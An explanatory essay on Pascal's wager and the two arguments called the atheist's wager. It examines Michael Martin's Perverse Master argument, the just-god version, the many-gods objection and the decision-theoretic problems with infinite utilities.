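# Michael Martin and the atheist's wager

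## Pascal's wager and the two arguments called the atheist's wager

Two different arguments share the name "the atheist's wager", and both turn Pascal's wager against belief in God. The American philosopher Michael Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagined a god who gives infinite bliss to people who believe in no god and infinite torment to people who believe in one, and concluded that unbelief is the better bet. The other argument is better known, and popular accounts usually credit it to Martin too. Its premise is that a just god would reward good people whether or not they believed in him, and its conclusion is that a person should live well and need not believe.

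Pascal's wager appears in the *Pensées*, a book that the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal left as unfinished notes. The wager takes up two pieces of paper, full of erasures and insertions, under the heading "Infinite—nothing". Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, distinguishes three main arguments that overlap in these notes. By "Pascal's wager", philosophers usually mean the third, which is that one should take steps to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the stake finite. Sirmond and Chillingworth had published similar reasoning in 1637 and 1638, before Pascal wrote. Pascal's contribution was to treat the matter as a calculation of chances and stakes.

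Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and he did not try to show that God does. Martin distinguishes evidential reasons, which make a belief more likely to be true, from beneficial reasons, which are reasons to hold a belief because holding it benefits the believer. Pascal offers a beneficial reason. He did not suppose that anyone could start believing by an act of will, so he advised unbelievers to go to mass, take the sacraments, and let belief grow from the practice.

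### The table and its arithmetic

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, sets out a choice as a table. The rows are the acts open to a person, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the person values it. Pascal's first argument needs no exact numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Salvation | Life as before |
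| Wager against God | Misery | Life as before |

Wagering for God does better in the left-hand column and equally well in the right-hand one. This relation is called weak dominance. One act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A person can then choose the dominant act without knowing how likely the states are, provided that the choice does not affect which state is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a stricter relation, superdominance, in which the worst outcome of one act is at least as good as the best outcome of the other. For example, an act with outcomes worth 5 and 1 in two states weakly dominates an act with outcomes worth 4 and 1 in the same states, but does not superdominate it, because the first act's worst outcome (1) is worse than the second act's best (4). In Pascal's first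 table, wagering for God meets both definitions.

The argument has two weak points. A strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero, can ignore the left-hand column and so has no reason to prefer either row. The right-hand column is also open to doubt. Pascal's own imaginary opponent objects that he may be wagering too much, since a religious life takes time and requires giving up pleasures. If God does not exist, the believer has made these sacrifices for nothing, so the two right-hand cells differ and wagering for God no longer dominates.

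Pascal admits the loss and weighs it against the possible gain, which requires expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a game costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected utility of playing, counted in dollars, is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. The expected utility of not playing is 0. According to decision theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which here is playing.

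Pascal first applies this reasoning to a case in which God is as likely to exist as not, with one life at stake and two or three lives to win. He then replaces the extra lives with an eternity of happiness, and the assumption of equal chances becomes idle. Let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be finite numbers of any size:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
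|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected utility of wagering for God is (∞ × *p*) + (*f*₁ × (1 − *p*)), which equals ∞. The expected utility of wagering against God is (*f*₂ × *p*) + (*f*₃ × (1 − *p*)), which is finite.

The wager depends on the step from ∞ × *p* to ∞. Suppose *p* is one in a billion. A reward of a billion units then adds one unit to the expected utility, and a reward of a billion billion units adds a billion. Whatever finite amount a person stands to lose, some finite reward is so large that a billionth of it exceeds that amount, and an infinite reward is larger still. The same holds for any other probability above zero. Subtracting the finite amount a person gives up to live religiously still leaves infinity. The step fails only when *p* is exactly zero, because ∞ × 0 is by the usual convention 0. Martin therefore corrects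 a textbook whose authors thought that the wager fails unless God's existence has a probability of one half.

The size of *p* does not matter, which gives the wager its power but also weakens it. Duff in 1986 and Hájek in 2003 pointed out that a person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it landed heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin-tosser's expected utility equals the believer's. The same is true of someone who ignores Pascal and eats a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that he will end up a believer anyway. Because every act then has infinite expected utility, maximising expected utility no longer favours belief. A reasonable repair is to break ties by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite reward, but Pascal's argument does not include this rule.

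Some critics reject infinite utility. Standard decision theory assumes that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is worth exactly as much to him as B. Let A be salvation, B one dollar and C nothing. If salvation is infinitely good, any gamble with a positive chance of it is worth more than the dollar, and a gamble with no chance of it is worth less, so no gamble is worth exactly one dollar. Anyone who uses infinite utilities must therefore give up that assumption, and Hájek has argued that rational people may do so.

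Readers of Pascal also disagree about the value of the cell marked *f*₂. Martin takes the cell to be hell and assigns it negative infinity. Others keep it finite, with some support from Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The value hardly affects Pascal's conclusion, because wagering for God is the better choice either way. It matters much more when a single act may lead to infinite bliss in one state and infinite torment in another, because the act's expected utility then contains the sum ∞ − ∞, which is undefined in the arithmetic that Pascal's argument relies on.

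### Other gods

Pascal's table has one column for God and one for everything else. The many-gods objection is that this leaves out other possible gods, who would reward other choices. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan says that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive, though he later qualifies that verdict.

Denis Diderot, the French Enlightenment philosopher, objected that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." If a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to become a Catholic, it is equally a reason to become a Muslim, and nobody can be both. J. L. Mackie added in 1982 that the one church that offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists or the Mormons, or that the saved might be Sunni Muslims or worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the objection does not depend on real religions.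 He imagined, for every real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* more than doing anything else. There are infinitely many such gods, and nothing in Pascal's reasoning favours one over another. A person who treats them all alike may have to give each an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number. An infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability need not be infinite, and if it is not, Pascal's argument fails even for his own God.

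In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek adds two conditions that a rival god must meet to damage the wager. The rival must offer an infinite reward, because otherwise a god who does offer one is the better bet, so Kali and Odin seem to drop out of Mackie's list. The rival's terms must also be incompatible with those of the other gods, so Cargile's gods do no damage if each of them would save a worshipper who was wrong about the number.

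Suppose that one rival meets both conditions, and that he rewards belief in himself:

| | Pascal's God exists | The rival god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in Pascal's God | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Believe in the rival god | finite | ∞ | finite |
| Believe in neither | finite | finite | finite |

Both kinds of believer now have an infinite expected utility, so the wager is no help in choosing between their gods. The unbeliever in the bottom row still comes last. Diderot's objection about the imam therefore undermines the argument for Catholicism in particular, but not the argument for believing in some god. Jeff Jordan has defended the wager on roughly these lines. He compares the undecided person to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay when it would do better to pick either one.

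A god who rewards unbelief removes that refuge, because he puts an infinite reward in the bottom row. Martin's being, whom he calls the Perverse Master, does this and also punishes belief in any supernatural being with infinite torment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes describe him more loosely, as a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Under that description, a devout Catholic who has never wagered for such a being would receive the reward along with the atheist, so unbelief would have no advantage over Catholicism, whereas in Martin's version the Catholic would be punished.

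The just-god argument changes the table in another way. Its god rewards good believers and good unbelievers equally, so neither belief nor unbelief adds to the reward.

### Who said what

It is odd that Martin is credited with both arguments, since their gods behave so differently. The online encyclopedia article *Atheist's Wager* sets out the just-god table, reports that Martin argues from it that a good life dominates an evil one, and cites pages 232–238 of his 1990 book *Atheism: A Philosophical Justification*. Fandom's *Atheist's Wager* names Martin only in a footnote citing the same pages, and its wording is too close to the encyclopedia article's for the two to count as independent sources.

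Martin's 1983 article does not support them, because it includes no just god and none of its tables has a row for a good or an evil life. The nearest thing is a being who gives everyone an infinite reward, whom Martin introduces only to pair him with an opposite who punishes everyone, both regardless of belief or conduct. Martin credits earlier writers with a brief sketch of the reversal of Pascal's wager, citing Antony Flew's *God and Philosophy* (1966), and presents his own work as the first detailed development of it.

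*Zakład ateisty* ("The Atheist's Wager"), by the Polish philosopher Marek Wójtowicz, is the best guide to the argument in Martin's 1990 book and gives page references. Wójtowicz places the Perverse Master on page 232, the Anti-Perverse Master on pages 232–233, the conclusion in favour of unbelief on page 234, and answers to objections on pages 234–236. He also quotes a remark from page 238 that the beneficial argument has no leading role if the book's evidential arguments are correct. His references cover every page in the range that popular accounts cite, except page 237. The just-god table appears later in his study, among versions that he calls clearly different from Martin's original. He took the table from an online encyclopedia, so his study is not independent evidence of its origin.

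The book's contents page, put online by its publisher, Temple University Press, fits his account. Chapter 9, "Beneficial Arguments for God", has a section called "Pascal's Argument" and another on William James, and no heading in the book mentions an atheist's wager. Chapter 8 includes "The Argument from Reward" and "The Argument from Justice", but the chapter title classes them as minor arguments for God. In *“Atheism”: A Retrospective*, Graham Oppy quotes Martin's verdict that Pascal's and James's beneficial arguments both fail.

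All this evidence about the book is second-hand. It comes from Wójtowicz's citations, a list of headings and Oppy's quotations, not from the text of pages 232–238, so there could still be a passing remark about a just god on page 237 or elsewhere. But Wójtowicz was collecting versions of the atheist's wager, and he is unlikely to have missed a table of good and evil lives in the middle of the passage he was analysing. Most probably someone attached the reference for Martin's argument to a different argument with the same name, and later writers copied the mistake. It is not known who first drew up the just-god table.

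There is no good evidence that Martin coined the name "atheist's wager". The phrase does not occur in the 1983 article. In the remark on page 238, Martin writes of a beneficial argument for atheism, and Wójtowicz added the words "atheist's wager" beside it in square brackets with his own initials. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek has since used the name for a different idea. His 2010 article "Atheist Wager" takes up an unpublished thought of Diderot's, that one should live morally and also reject God's existence. Žižek treats this as a reversal of Pascal because the person who follows it loses whether or not God exists, and he sees that willingness to lose as an authentic form of faith.

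## Martin's argument from a god who rewards unbelief

Pascal's wager needs only a probability above zero that God exists. Martin makes the same assumption about the Perverse Master, who rewards unbelief and punishes belief in any supernatural being, including himself. His reason is that such a being is not logically impossible. Let *p*₁ be the probability that God exists, *p*₂ the probability that the Perverse Master exists and *p*₃ the probability that neither does. The three add up to 1.

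| | God exists (*p*₁) | The Perverse Master exists (*p*₂) | Neither exists (*p*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | −*z* |
| Believe in the Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | *x* |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | ∞ | *y* |

If neither being exists, a believer in God loses *z* and an unbeliever gains *y*. The amount *x* is also finite, and its size makes no difference.

Belief in the Perverse Master leads to infinite torment whichever of the two beings exists, so its expected utility is −∞ and Martin ranks it last. The expected utility of belief in God is (∞ × *p*₁) + (−∞ × *p*₂) − (*z* × *p*₃). Martin lets the two infinite terms cancel, which leaves −*z* × *p*₃. For unbelief, the signs of the infinite terms are reversed, and cancelling them leaves *y* × *p*₃. This is a gain, while the result for belief in God is a loss, so unbelief is the better choice. The choice now depends on how believers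 and unbelievers fare in a world without gods, where Pascal conceded that a religious life has drawbacks.

Other writers had imagined a god who prefers unbelievers before Martin did. Antony Flew, whose 1966 sketch Martin cites, maintained in 1960 that Pascal had overlooked infinitely many possibilities. Martin answers that far fewer are enough to refute Pascal, though having infinitely many helps the case for unbelief. Duncan, following Jeff Jordan, traces the use of such a god against Pascal to an 1898 essay by the English critic Leslie Stephen. He also finds a similar thought in David Hume's dialogues on religion, where a speaker suggests that a god who took offence at human folly would have compassion only for philosophical sceptics.

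### Adding more gods

Martin next adds an Anti-Perverse Master, who gives an infinite reward to people who believe in the Perverse Master or in himself, and nothing to anyone else. Let *q* be the probability that he exists:

| | God exists (*p*₁) | The Perverse Master exists (*p*₂) | The Anti-Perverse Master exists (*q*) | None exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | 0 | finite loss |
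| Believe in the Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ | finite loss |
| Believe in the Anti-Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ | finite loss |
| Believe in none | −∞ | ∞ | 0 | finite gain |

According to Martin, all the infinite values cancel, so the last column determines the choice. But they do not cancel, even if one pairs off each ∞ with a −∞. The two middle rows each contain two infinite torments and one infinite bliss, so one torment is left over. For these rows to balance, *q* would have to equal *p*₁ + *p*₂, making the Anti-Perverse Master as probable as God and the Perverse Master together. The mistake does not help the believer in God, because the top and bottom rows each have one ∞ and one −∞. It does show that adding a column balances the infinite values only if the probabilities are also right.

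Martin nevertheless generalises the argument to any number of gods. He says that for any supernatural being a believer proposes, one can conceive of another whose rewards and punishments tend to cancel the first's. He therefore reduces the table to two columns. Every cell is zero in the column where some supernatural being exists. In the column where none exists, each kind of belief has some finite value and unbelief has the highest.

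One objection is that once the unbeliever has added a god to cancel the believer's advantage, the believer can add another to restore it. Martin replies that the unbeliever can then cancel the new advantage, and so on for ever, so that the infinite values cancel "over the long run". This reply fails. If each move by the believer adds one unit to the side of belief and each move by the unbeliever takes it away, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. It never settles, and the two sides are level only if the exchange stops after the unbeliever's turn.

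In his other reply, which does not need an endless supply of gods, Martin treats the argument as a contest. An unbeliever can trap anyone who reasons like Pascal by getting him to admit that one more being might exist. The believer may use the same tactic, but Martin thinks it would help him little, because a believer wants to argue for one particular God and gains nothing by introducing strange ones. This may be true of religious debates, but it does not tell a person deciding alone what to believe, because that person has no opponent who could run out of gods to propose. Wójtowicz reports that in the 1990 book Martin also called endlessly enlarging the table absurd in practice, but the unbeliever's half of the exchange is just as endless.

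### Infinity minus infinity

A more basic fault is that the cancelling step treats ∞ − ∞ as 0. Graham Oppy notes in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* that this sum is undefined. Pascal's argument relies on the rule that ∞ + 5 = ∞. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, subtracting ∞ from both sides would give 5 = 0. Wójtowicz repeats Martin's mistake when he reconstructs the argument, writing the step as ∞ + (−∞) = 0.

The expected utilities of belief in God and unbelief are therefore both undefined, so neither is higher. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, get the same result from a table with Christianity, Islam and "Atheism+", a possibility they take from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober. Under Atheism+, undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Each row of the table contains one infinite reward and two infinite punishments, so the calculation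 cannot rank the rows. The example also shows that the reward for unbelief need not come from a god.

Other decision rules do not settle the choice between belief and unbelief either. Neither act weakly dominates the other, because belief in God does better if God exists and unbelief does better if the Perverse Master exists. Martin applies two further rules, meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown, to Pascal's original table. The maximax rule selects the act with the best possible outcome, and the minimax rule selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In Pascal's table, both rules select belief. In Martin's table, both give a tie, because belief in God and unbelief have the same best outcome, infinite bliss, and the same worst outcome, infinite torment.

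Martin's table refutes Pascal's calculation, since belief in God no longer has an infinite expected utility, but it gives no reason to prefer unbelief.

### A large finite reward

The simplest repair is to replace ∞ with a very large finite number *U*, and −∞ with −*U*. Ordinary arithmetic then applies:

- Expected utility of belief in God: *U*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − *zp*₃
- Expected utility of unbelief: *U*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + *yp*₃

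Subtracting the second line from the first, belief beats unbelief by 2*U*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − (*z* + *y*)*p*₃. If the two gods are equally probable, the first term is zero and unbelief wins by (*z* + *y*)*p*₃, just as Martin said. If they are not, the first term is usually enormous. The table below takes *U* as 1,000,000,000, *z* and *y* as 5, and *p*₃ as 0.9:

| God (*p*₁) | Perverse Master (*p*₂) | Better choice | Margin |
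|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Unbelief | 9 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | Belief in God | 39,999,991 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | Unbelief | 40,000,009 |

With these figures, belief is the better bet if God is more probable than the Perverse Master by more than 4.5 billionths. A larger *U* lowers this threshold. Martin's argument therefore works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal or the Perverse Master is more probable. In the latter case unbelief is easily the better bet, but this result depends on the comparison between the two gods and has nothing to do with the ordinary disadvantages of religion.

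Hájek objects to finite values for salvation, arguing that a perfect God would not offer a reward that he could have made better. Duncan replies that the number only represents the idea that salvation outweighs any worldly good, so it can be as large as that idea requires. In any case, the result does not depend on *U* being finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes describe infinite numbers, called hyperreal and surreal numbers, that behave much like ordinary ones under multiplication and subtraction. If *U* is one of these, *U* − *U* is 0 and Martin's terms cancel when *p*₁ equals *p*₂. But if *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂ by any ordinary amount, however small, the advantage of belief is infinite.

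Jackson and Rogers offer a different repair, in which an afterlife gives a finite amount of happiness or suffering each year and the number of years grows without limit. In their example, Peter gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and Islam 0.03. Atheism is his best choice if he counts only the first hundred years. As the period lengthens, atheism drops to joint last, and in the limit Islam comes first. Unbelief could come first only if Peter also gave Atheism+ a high enough probability.

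### Are the two gods equally probable?

If a rival god offers the same reward as Pascal's God, the decision depends on which god is more probable, which is a matter of evidence. Martin gave evidence priority, writing in his 1990 book that beneficial reasons for believing in God should have "only a supplementary role" (quoted in Oppy's retrospective on *Atheism*).

In a 1985 book defending Pascal, Nicholas Rescher argued that the wager depends on what people are "prepared to deem to be real possibilities", and that most people give strange gods a probability of zero. Martin replied in 1990 that Pascal had offered no reason to give God a probability above zero either, and that we would be justified in ruling out the Perverse Master only if the idea of him were contradictory. Wójtowicz accepts the logic of this reply but thinks it misses Pascal's purpose. Pascal was writing for people who already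 thought God might exist, and most of them would have dismissed the Perverse Master.

Oppy (1990), in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, argues that what an audience believes does not settle what it ought to believe. Someone who thinks reason is powerless on such questions has no grounds for ranking the Christian God above a god who favours agnostics and atheists because they followed the evidence, and cannot rule out, for any number *n*, a god who rewards all and only people who live for exactly *n* years. Oppy concludes that such a person should give each of these gods no more than an infinitesimal probability. This is a strong case against setting the Perverse Master's probability at zero while keeping God's above it. But it depends on the premise that reason is powerless here, which anyone who thinks there is some evidence about God can reject. Without that premise, Martin has shown at most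 that both probabilities are above zero, and they could still differ by far more than 4.5 billionths.

Jordan thinks there is such evidence. Generations of believers and critics have examined the traditional religions, but a god whom a philosopher has just invented has passed no such test. Jordan calls invented gods "maximally implausible" and would leave them out of the table, just as someone tossing a coin ignores the chance that it will land on its edge. Lawrence Pasternack (2012), in an article also called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, replies that earlier generations knew too little for their approval to count for much. Thomas Aquinas may have been as able as Isaac Newton, but he did not know the principle of inertia, which undermines his argument that motion requires a first mover. Pasternack also points out that the first Christians and the first Muslims had no tradition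 behind them, so by Jordan's standard they should have rejected their own religions.

Other defenders say that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of about 1660, for whom Catholicism and atheism were the only serious options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Paul Saka replies that these people knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient and New World paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. Saka and Pasternack show that tradition is weak evidence, but weak evidence may be enough to favor belief. If it makes God more probable than the Perverse Master by one in a million, the expected value of believing is higher by nearly 2,000 in the example above.

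William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when they prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. They argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god, because all the other traditional attributes follow from perfection, while the description of any rival leaves questions open. Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argues that simplicity does not solve the problem of choosing between equally probable gods. The wager also needs a god who saves believers and excludes unbelievers, but Duncan argues that a morally perfect god would not exclude anyone for an innocent belief.

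Some evidence favours the Perverse Master over God. Martin holds that evil is evidence against God's existence. Evil counts against a god who is both good and all-powerful, but hardly against a being who torments people for their beliefs. Martin's other reasons for doubting supernatural beings, such as the difficulty of testing claims about them, count against both gods.

### Rules for choosing between infinite rewards

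Schlesinger also proposed breaking ties by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite reward. Duncan supports the idea with two lotteries. An urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. A ticket called Safe Bet wins infinite happiness if a black ball is drawn, and a ticket called Long Shot wins it if the white ball is drawn. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet it would be absurd to be indifferent between them.

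Roy Sorensen has called Schlesinger's rule ad hoc. The rule does not strictly apply to Martin's table, where the expected utilities are undefined rather than infinite, but it does apply if the gods annihilate the people they reject instead of tormenting them. Belief in God is then the better choice whenever God is even slightly more probable than the Perverse Master, and the ordinary burdens of religion matter only if the two are equally probable.

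Paul Bartha has tried to make such comparisons more rigorous with a model that Oppy explains in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. Salvation has a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. A person starts with a probability for each possibility and calculates the expected utility of betting on it. The person then multiplies each probability by the expected utility of the matching bet, divides by the average expected utility, and repeats the process. Bartha accepts only probabilities that the process returns to after a small disturbance, including the addition of a new god.

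When applied to Martin's table, this procedure reduces the Perverse Master's probability to 0 in one round. Suppose that God and the Perverse Master each start with a probability of 0.05, and the probability that neither exists is 0.9. A bet on God is worth 0.05, a bet on the Perverse Master is worth 0, and unbelief is worth 0.05, because the Perverse Master would reward it. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.0475. After one round, the probability of God is about 0.053, that of the Perverse Master is 0, and that of neither is about 0.947. Unbelief is now worth 0, because only the Perverse Master would have rewarded it, so the next round raises God's probability to 1.

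This is hard to accept as a reason to believe that God is more probable. The Perverse Master drops out because he does not reward people who bet on him, which has no bearing on whether he exists. Oppy doubts that utilities alone can ever justify a change in probabilities. He also describes gods that the model handles badly. One is a group of gods who each reward a bet on any member of the group, which can be as good a bet as a single jealous god. Another is a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to bet. The updating rule does not apply to this god, because he rewards something other than a bet. Bartha was unsure whether his conditions excluded every rival.

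Duncan offers a better reason for not ranking God first. He compares a god who saves only Christians with a god who saves only unbelievers. The New Testament is some evidence for the former, though Duncan thinks it extremely weak. He considers both gods very improbable because both treat people unjustly. But Pascal's wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and among them unbelievers respect the evidence while believers go beyond it. A god who saves unbelievers would at least reward an intellectual virtue, which makes him slightly less implausible. Duncan concludes that nobody can weigh the scriptural point against the moral one precisely enough to say which god is more probable.

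This reasoning gives less support to the Perverse Master, who torments every believer, including one with excellent evidence. Even where it succeeds, it does not show that the two probabilities are equal, as Martin needs. Not knowing which of two probabilities is larger is different from judging them equal, just as knowing only that a lottery ticket will win or lose does not make its chance of winning one half. A person who cannot tell whether God is more probable than the rival by more than 4.5 billionths cannot tell which choice is better. Duncan therefore claims only that the wager favours neither side, whereas Martin claimed that it favours unbelief.

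## The argument that a just god would reward good unbelievers

Martin's argument needs two opposed gods to be equally probable. The just-god argument needs only one god, who judges people by how they live and ignores what they believe. A person chooses both how to live and whether to believe, so the table has four rows:

| | A just god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Good life with belief | ∞ | *x* |
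| Good life without belief | ∞ | *x* |
| Evil life with belief | −∞ | −*x* |
| Evil life without belief | −∞ | −*x* |

The infinite values stand for heaven and hell. The finite amount *x* is the good that a good person leaves in the world, and −*x* is the harm that an evil person leaves. A good life is better than an evil one in both columns. The right-hand column counts benefits to other people, whereas Pascal counted only benefits to the person choosing. A selfish person might therefore prefer an evil life if there is no god to punish him. But if he goes by expected utility, he too should choose a good life, because any chance of a just god gives a good life an expected utility of ∞ and an evil life one of −∞.

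The two rows for a good life are identical, so the table gives no reason to prefer unbelief. Wójtowicz therefore doubts that the argument should be called an atheist's wager, since it is an objection to Pascal's conclusion but does not show that atheism is better than theism. Randolph Feezell (2019) defends a similar position, which he calls the "agnostic wager". He argues that if God exists but we do not know it, it does not matter whether we believe.

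### The cost of belief

A variant called the agnostic atheism wager, which Wójtowicz takes from the website RationalWiki, breaks the tie by treating religious practice as a waste of time. If no god exists, a good unbeliever still gets *x*, but a good believer gets *x* − *c*, where *c* is the loss from believing. If a just god exists, both get ∞. Unbelief therefore weakly dominates belief. Expected utility alone would not favor unbelief, because it is infinite for both options whatever the value of *c*.

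The variant works only if *c* is above zero. Martin needs the same assumption for his own argument and gives several reasons for it. Worship can take up long hours, and some churches demand tithes, penances or an ascetic life. He also argues that unbelief has practical value because people who expect no divine help must deal with humanity's problems themselves, psychological value because hoping for help that will never come is childish, and epistemic value because it is bad to believe something false. Martin admits that religion may comfort people in a crisis, but he thinks perceptive believers will soon be disappointed if no god exists.

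Some of these reasons are weak. Belief need not make people passive, and Martin himself mentions a god who wants his creatures to be self-reliant, whose followers would avoid the practical and psychological disadvantages. A believer who hopes for heaven will not be disappointed if there is none, since he will die without finding out. Only hopes about this life, such as the hope that prayer will cure a sick child, can end in disappointment. It is harder to deny that being mistaken is an epistemic disadvantage, but if a just god exists, the unbeliever is the one who is mistaken. If the reward is infinite, this disadvantage makes no difference. If the reward is merely very large, the unbeliever does slightly worse than the believer when a just god exists, and unbelief no longer weakly dominates.

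Pascal first concedes that belief has a cost, but at the end of the wager he promises that the believer will "gain in this life", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. The believer will give up glory and luxury but become humble, grateful, generous and truthful. If Pascal is right about this gain, *c* is negative and belief weakly dominates unbelief in the just-god table. However, that table compares a good believer with a good unbeliever, who is presumably generous and truthful already. These virtues favour belief only if believers are more likely to acquire them.

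The evidence about *c* is mixed. McBrayer (2014), in *The Wager Renewed*, argues that belief in God is good for the believer whether or not there is evidence that God exists. Wójtowicz finds that research on religion's effects on morality, family life, drug use and health gives no clear answer. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Paul Saka notes that some studies link religious belief to higher well-being for individuals but lower well-being for societies. The individual effect matters more for Pascal's table, but the just-god table also counts the good a person does in the world. Averages are also a poor guide to one person's choice. Joining a church may bring a lonely man friends but require another man to give up the partner he loves. The agnostic atheism wager is therefore sound for some people and not for others, even if the only possible god is a just one.

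### Bringing back Pascal's God

Neither version of the table includes the god Pascal had in mind. Suppose that someone gives a just god a probability of 0.20 and a god who rewards only believers a probability of 0.01:

| | Just god (0.20) | God who rewards only believers (0.01) | No god (0.79) | Chance of infinite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good believer | ∞ | ∞ | *x* − *c* | 0.21 |
| Good unbeliever | ∞ | finite | *x* | 0.20 |

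Unbelief no longer weakly dominates, because the believer does better if Pascal's God exists. Both expected utilities are infinite, but Schlesinger's rule of choosing the best chance of an infinite reward favours belief. A large finite reward also favours belief. If the reward is worth 1,000,000,000, the believer is 10 worse off than the unbeliever when no god exists, and the unbeliever gets nothing from Pascal's God, the expected utility of belief is higher by (0.01 × 1,000,000,000) − (0.79 × 10), or about 9,999,992.

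Making the just god more probable does not strengthen the objection to Pascal. If his probability is 0.90, the believer's chance of the reward is 0.91, the unbeliever's is 0.90, and the gap is still 0.01. Pascal's argument depends on the difference between believing and not believing, and a god who ignores belief adds the same amount to the value of each. He makes belief irrelevant if he is the only god who might exist, but he does not offset a god who cares about it.

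Restoring the tie requires another possible god, one who rewards only honest unbelievers. If his probability is also 0.01, the believer and the unbeliever each have a 0.21 chance of the reward, and the worldly disadvantages of belief again decide the matter. But this god plays the same part in the argument as the Perverse Master, so the defender of unbelief must once more show that two rival gods are equally probable.

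Joshua Brecka, in the draft paper *Pascal's Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory*, argues that universal salvation makes the wager irrelevant, because everyone gets the reward. That is true only for someone who is certain that no god would exclude unbelievers. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a model with two possible gods, one who rewards everyone and a jealous one who rewards only his followers, and in this model the jealous god is the better bet. Jackson and Rogers think that belief might bring a greater reward even if everyone is saved, because heaven might have levels, with ten units of happiness a day on one and twelve on another. Brecka replies that permanent levels would be unjust, and that if people can move up after death, unbelievers can reach the highest level too.

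An extra chance of 0.01 may seem too small to matter when one already has 0.20. Brecka quotes Graham Oppy, who asks whether someone who holds 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery with an infinite prize should betray all his friends and family to get one more. Most people would say no, but mainly because betrayal is wrong, and going to mass does not usually betray anyone. The example helps the unbeliever only if wagering on a god who excludes good people is also wrong.

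### Is it wrong to reward belief?

Popular accounts credit J. L. Schellenberg with the view that a perfectly just god would be more likely to reward moral behaviour and intellectual honesty than belief for its own sake. Terence Penelhum made a stronger claim in 1971, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that it is immoral to deny eternal happiness to honest unbelievers, who are not to blame for their unbelief, and that anyone who adopts the belief for the sake of the reward becomes complicit. Philip Quinn replied in 1994 that God may give believers more than they deserve as long as he treats unbelievers justly, since generosity to one person does not wrong another. But Pascal's argument leaves open whether unbelievers are treated justly, and Quinn's reply does not excuse a god who torments them.

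Brecka thinks that even painlessly destroying unbelievers would be wrong. He imagines a farmer whose village is about to come under the rule of a new monarch. The monarch has ended poverty and brought peace, but reportedly tortures or executes anyone who refuses to swear loyalty. Brecka says that swearing would be wrong, though forgivable if the farmer did it out of fear. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that it is evil to admire an evil person while knowing what makes that person evil, even if the admirer never hurts anyone. Brecka concludes that there is a moral reason not to wager for a god who excludes unbelievers. Because refusing carries such great personal risk, he allows that it may be supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires).

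If Pascal's God has to be perfectly good, these arguments make him less probable. They do not rule out an unjust god who rewards believers, and the wager needs only a probability above zero. This does not affect Brecka's argument, which gives a moral reason to turn down a profitable bet. But that argument works equally well if the just god has no chance of existing, so it does not support the just-god table.

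It even counts against that table, whose god sends evil people to hell forever. Brecka considers infinite punishment unjust for any finite wrong. He also cites Ted Sider's argument that every test for entering heaven has borderline cases, so that of two almost identical people, one could receive eternal bliss and the other eternal torment. Wójtowicz objects that many people are neither clearly good nor clearly evil, that religions disagree about what goodness requires, and that people are poor judges of themselves. A god who punished people in proportion to their wrongs would avoid most of these problems, but the table would then no longer contain −∞.

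### Grace and conduct

Wójtowicz also points out that religions do not usually promise eternal life in return for good conduct alone. In Christian teaching, salvation depends on grace, which God gives freely and nobody can earn. This is a good reason not to identify the just god with the Christian God. It also makes the just god less probable for anyone who considers Christianity the only serious religious possibility, but it does not show that he is impossible.

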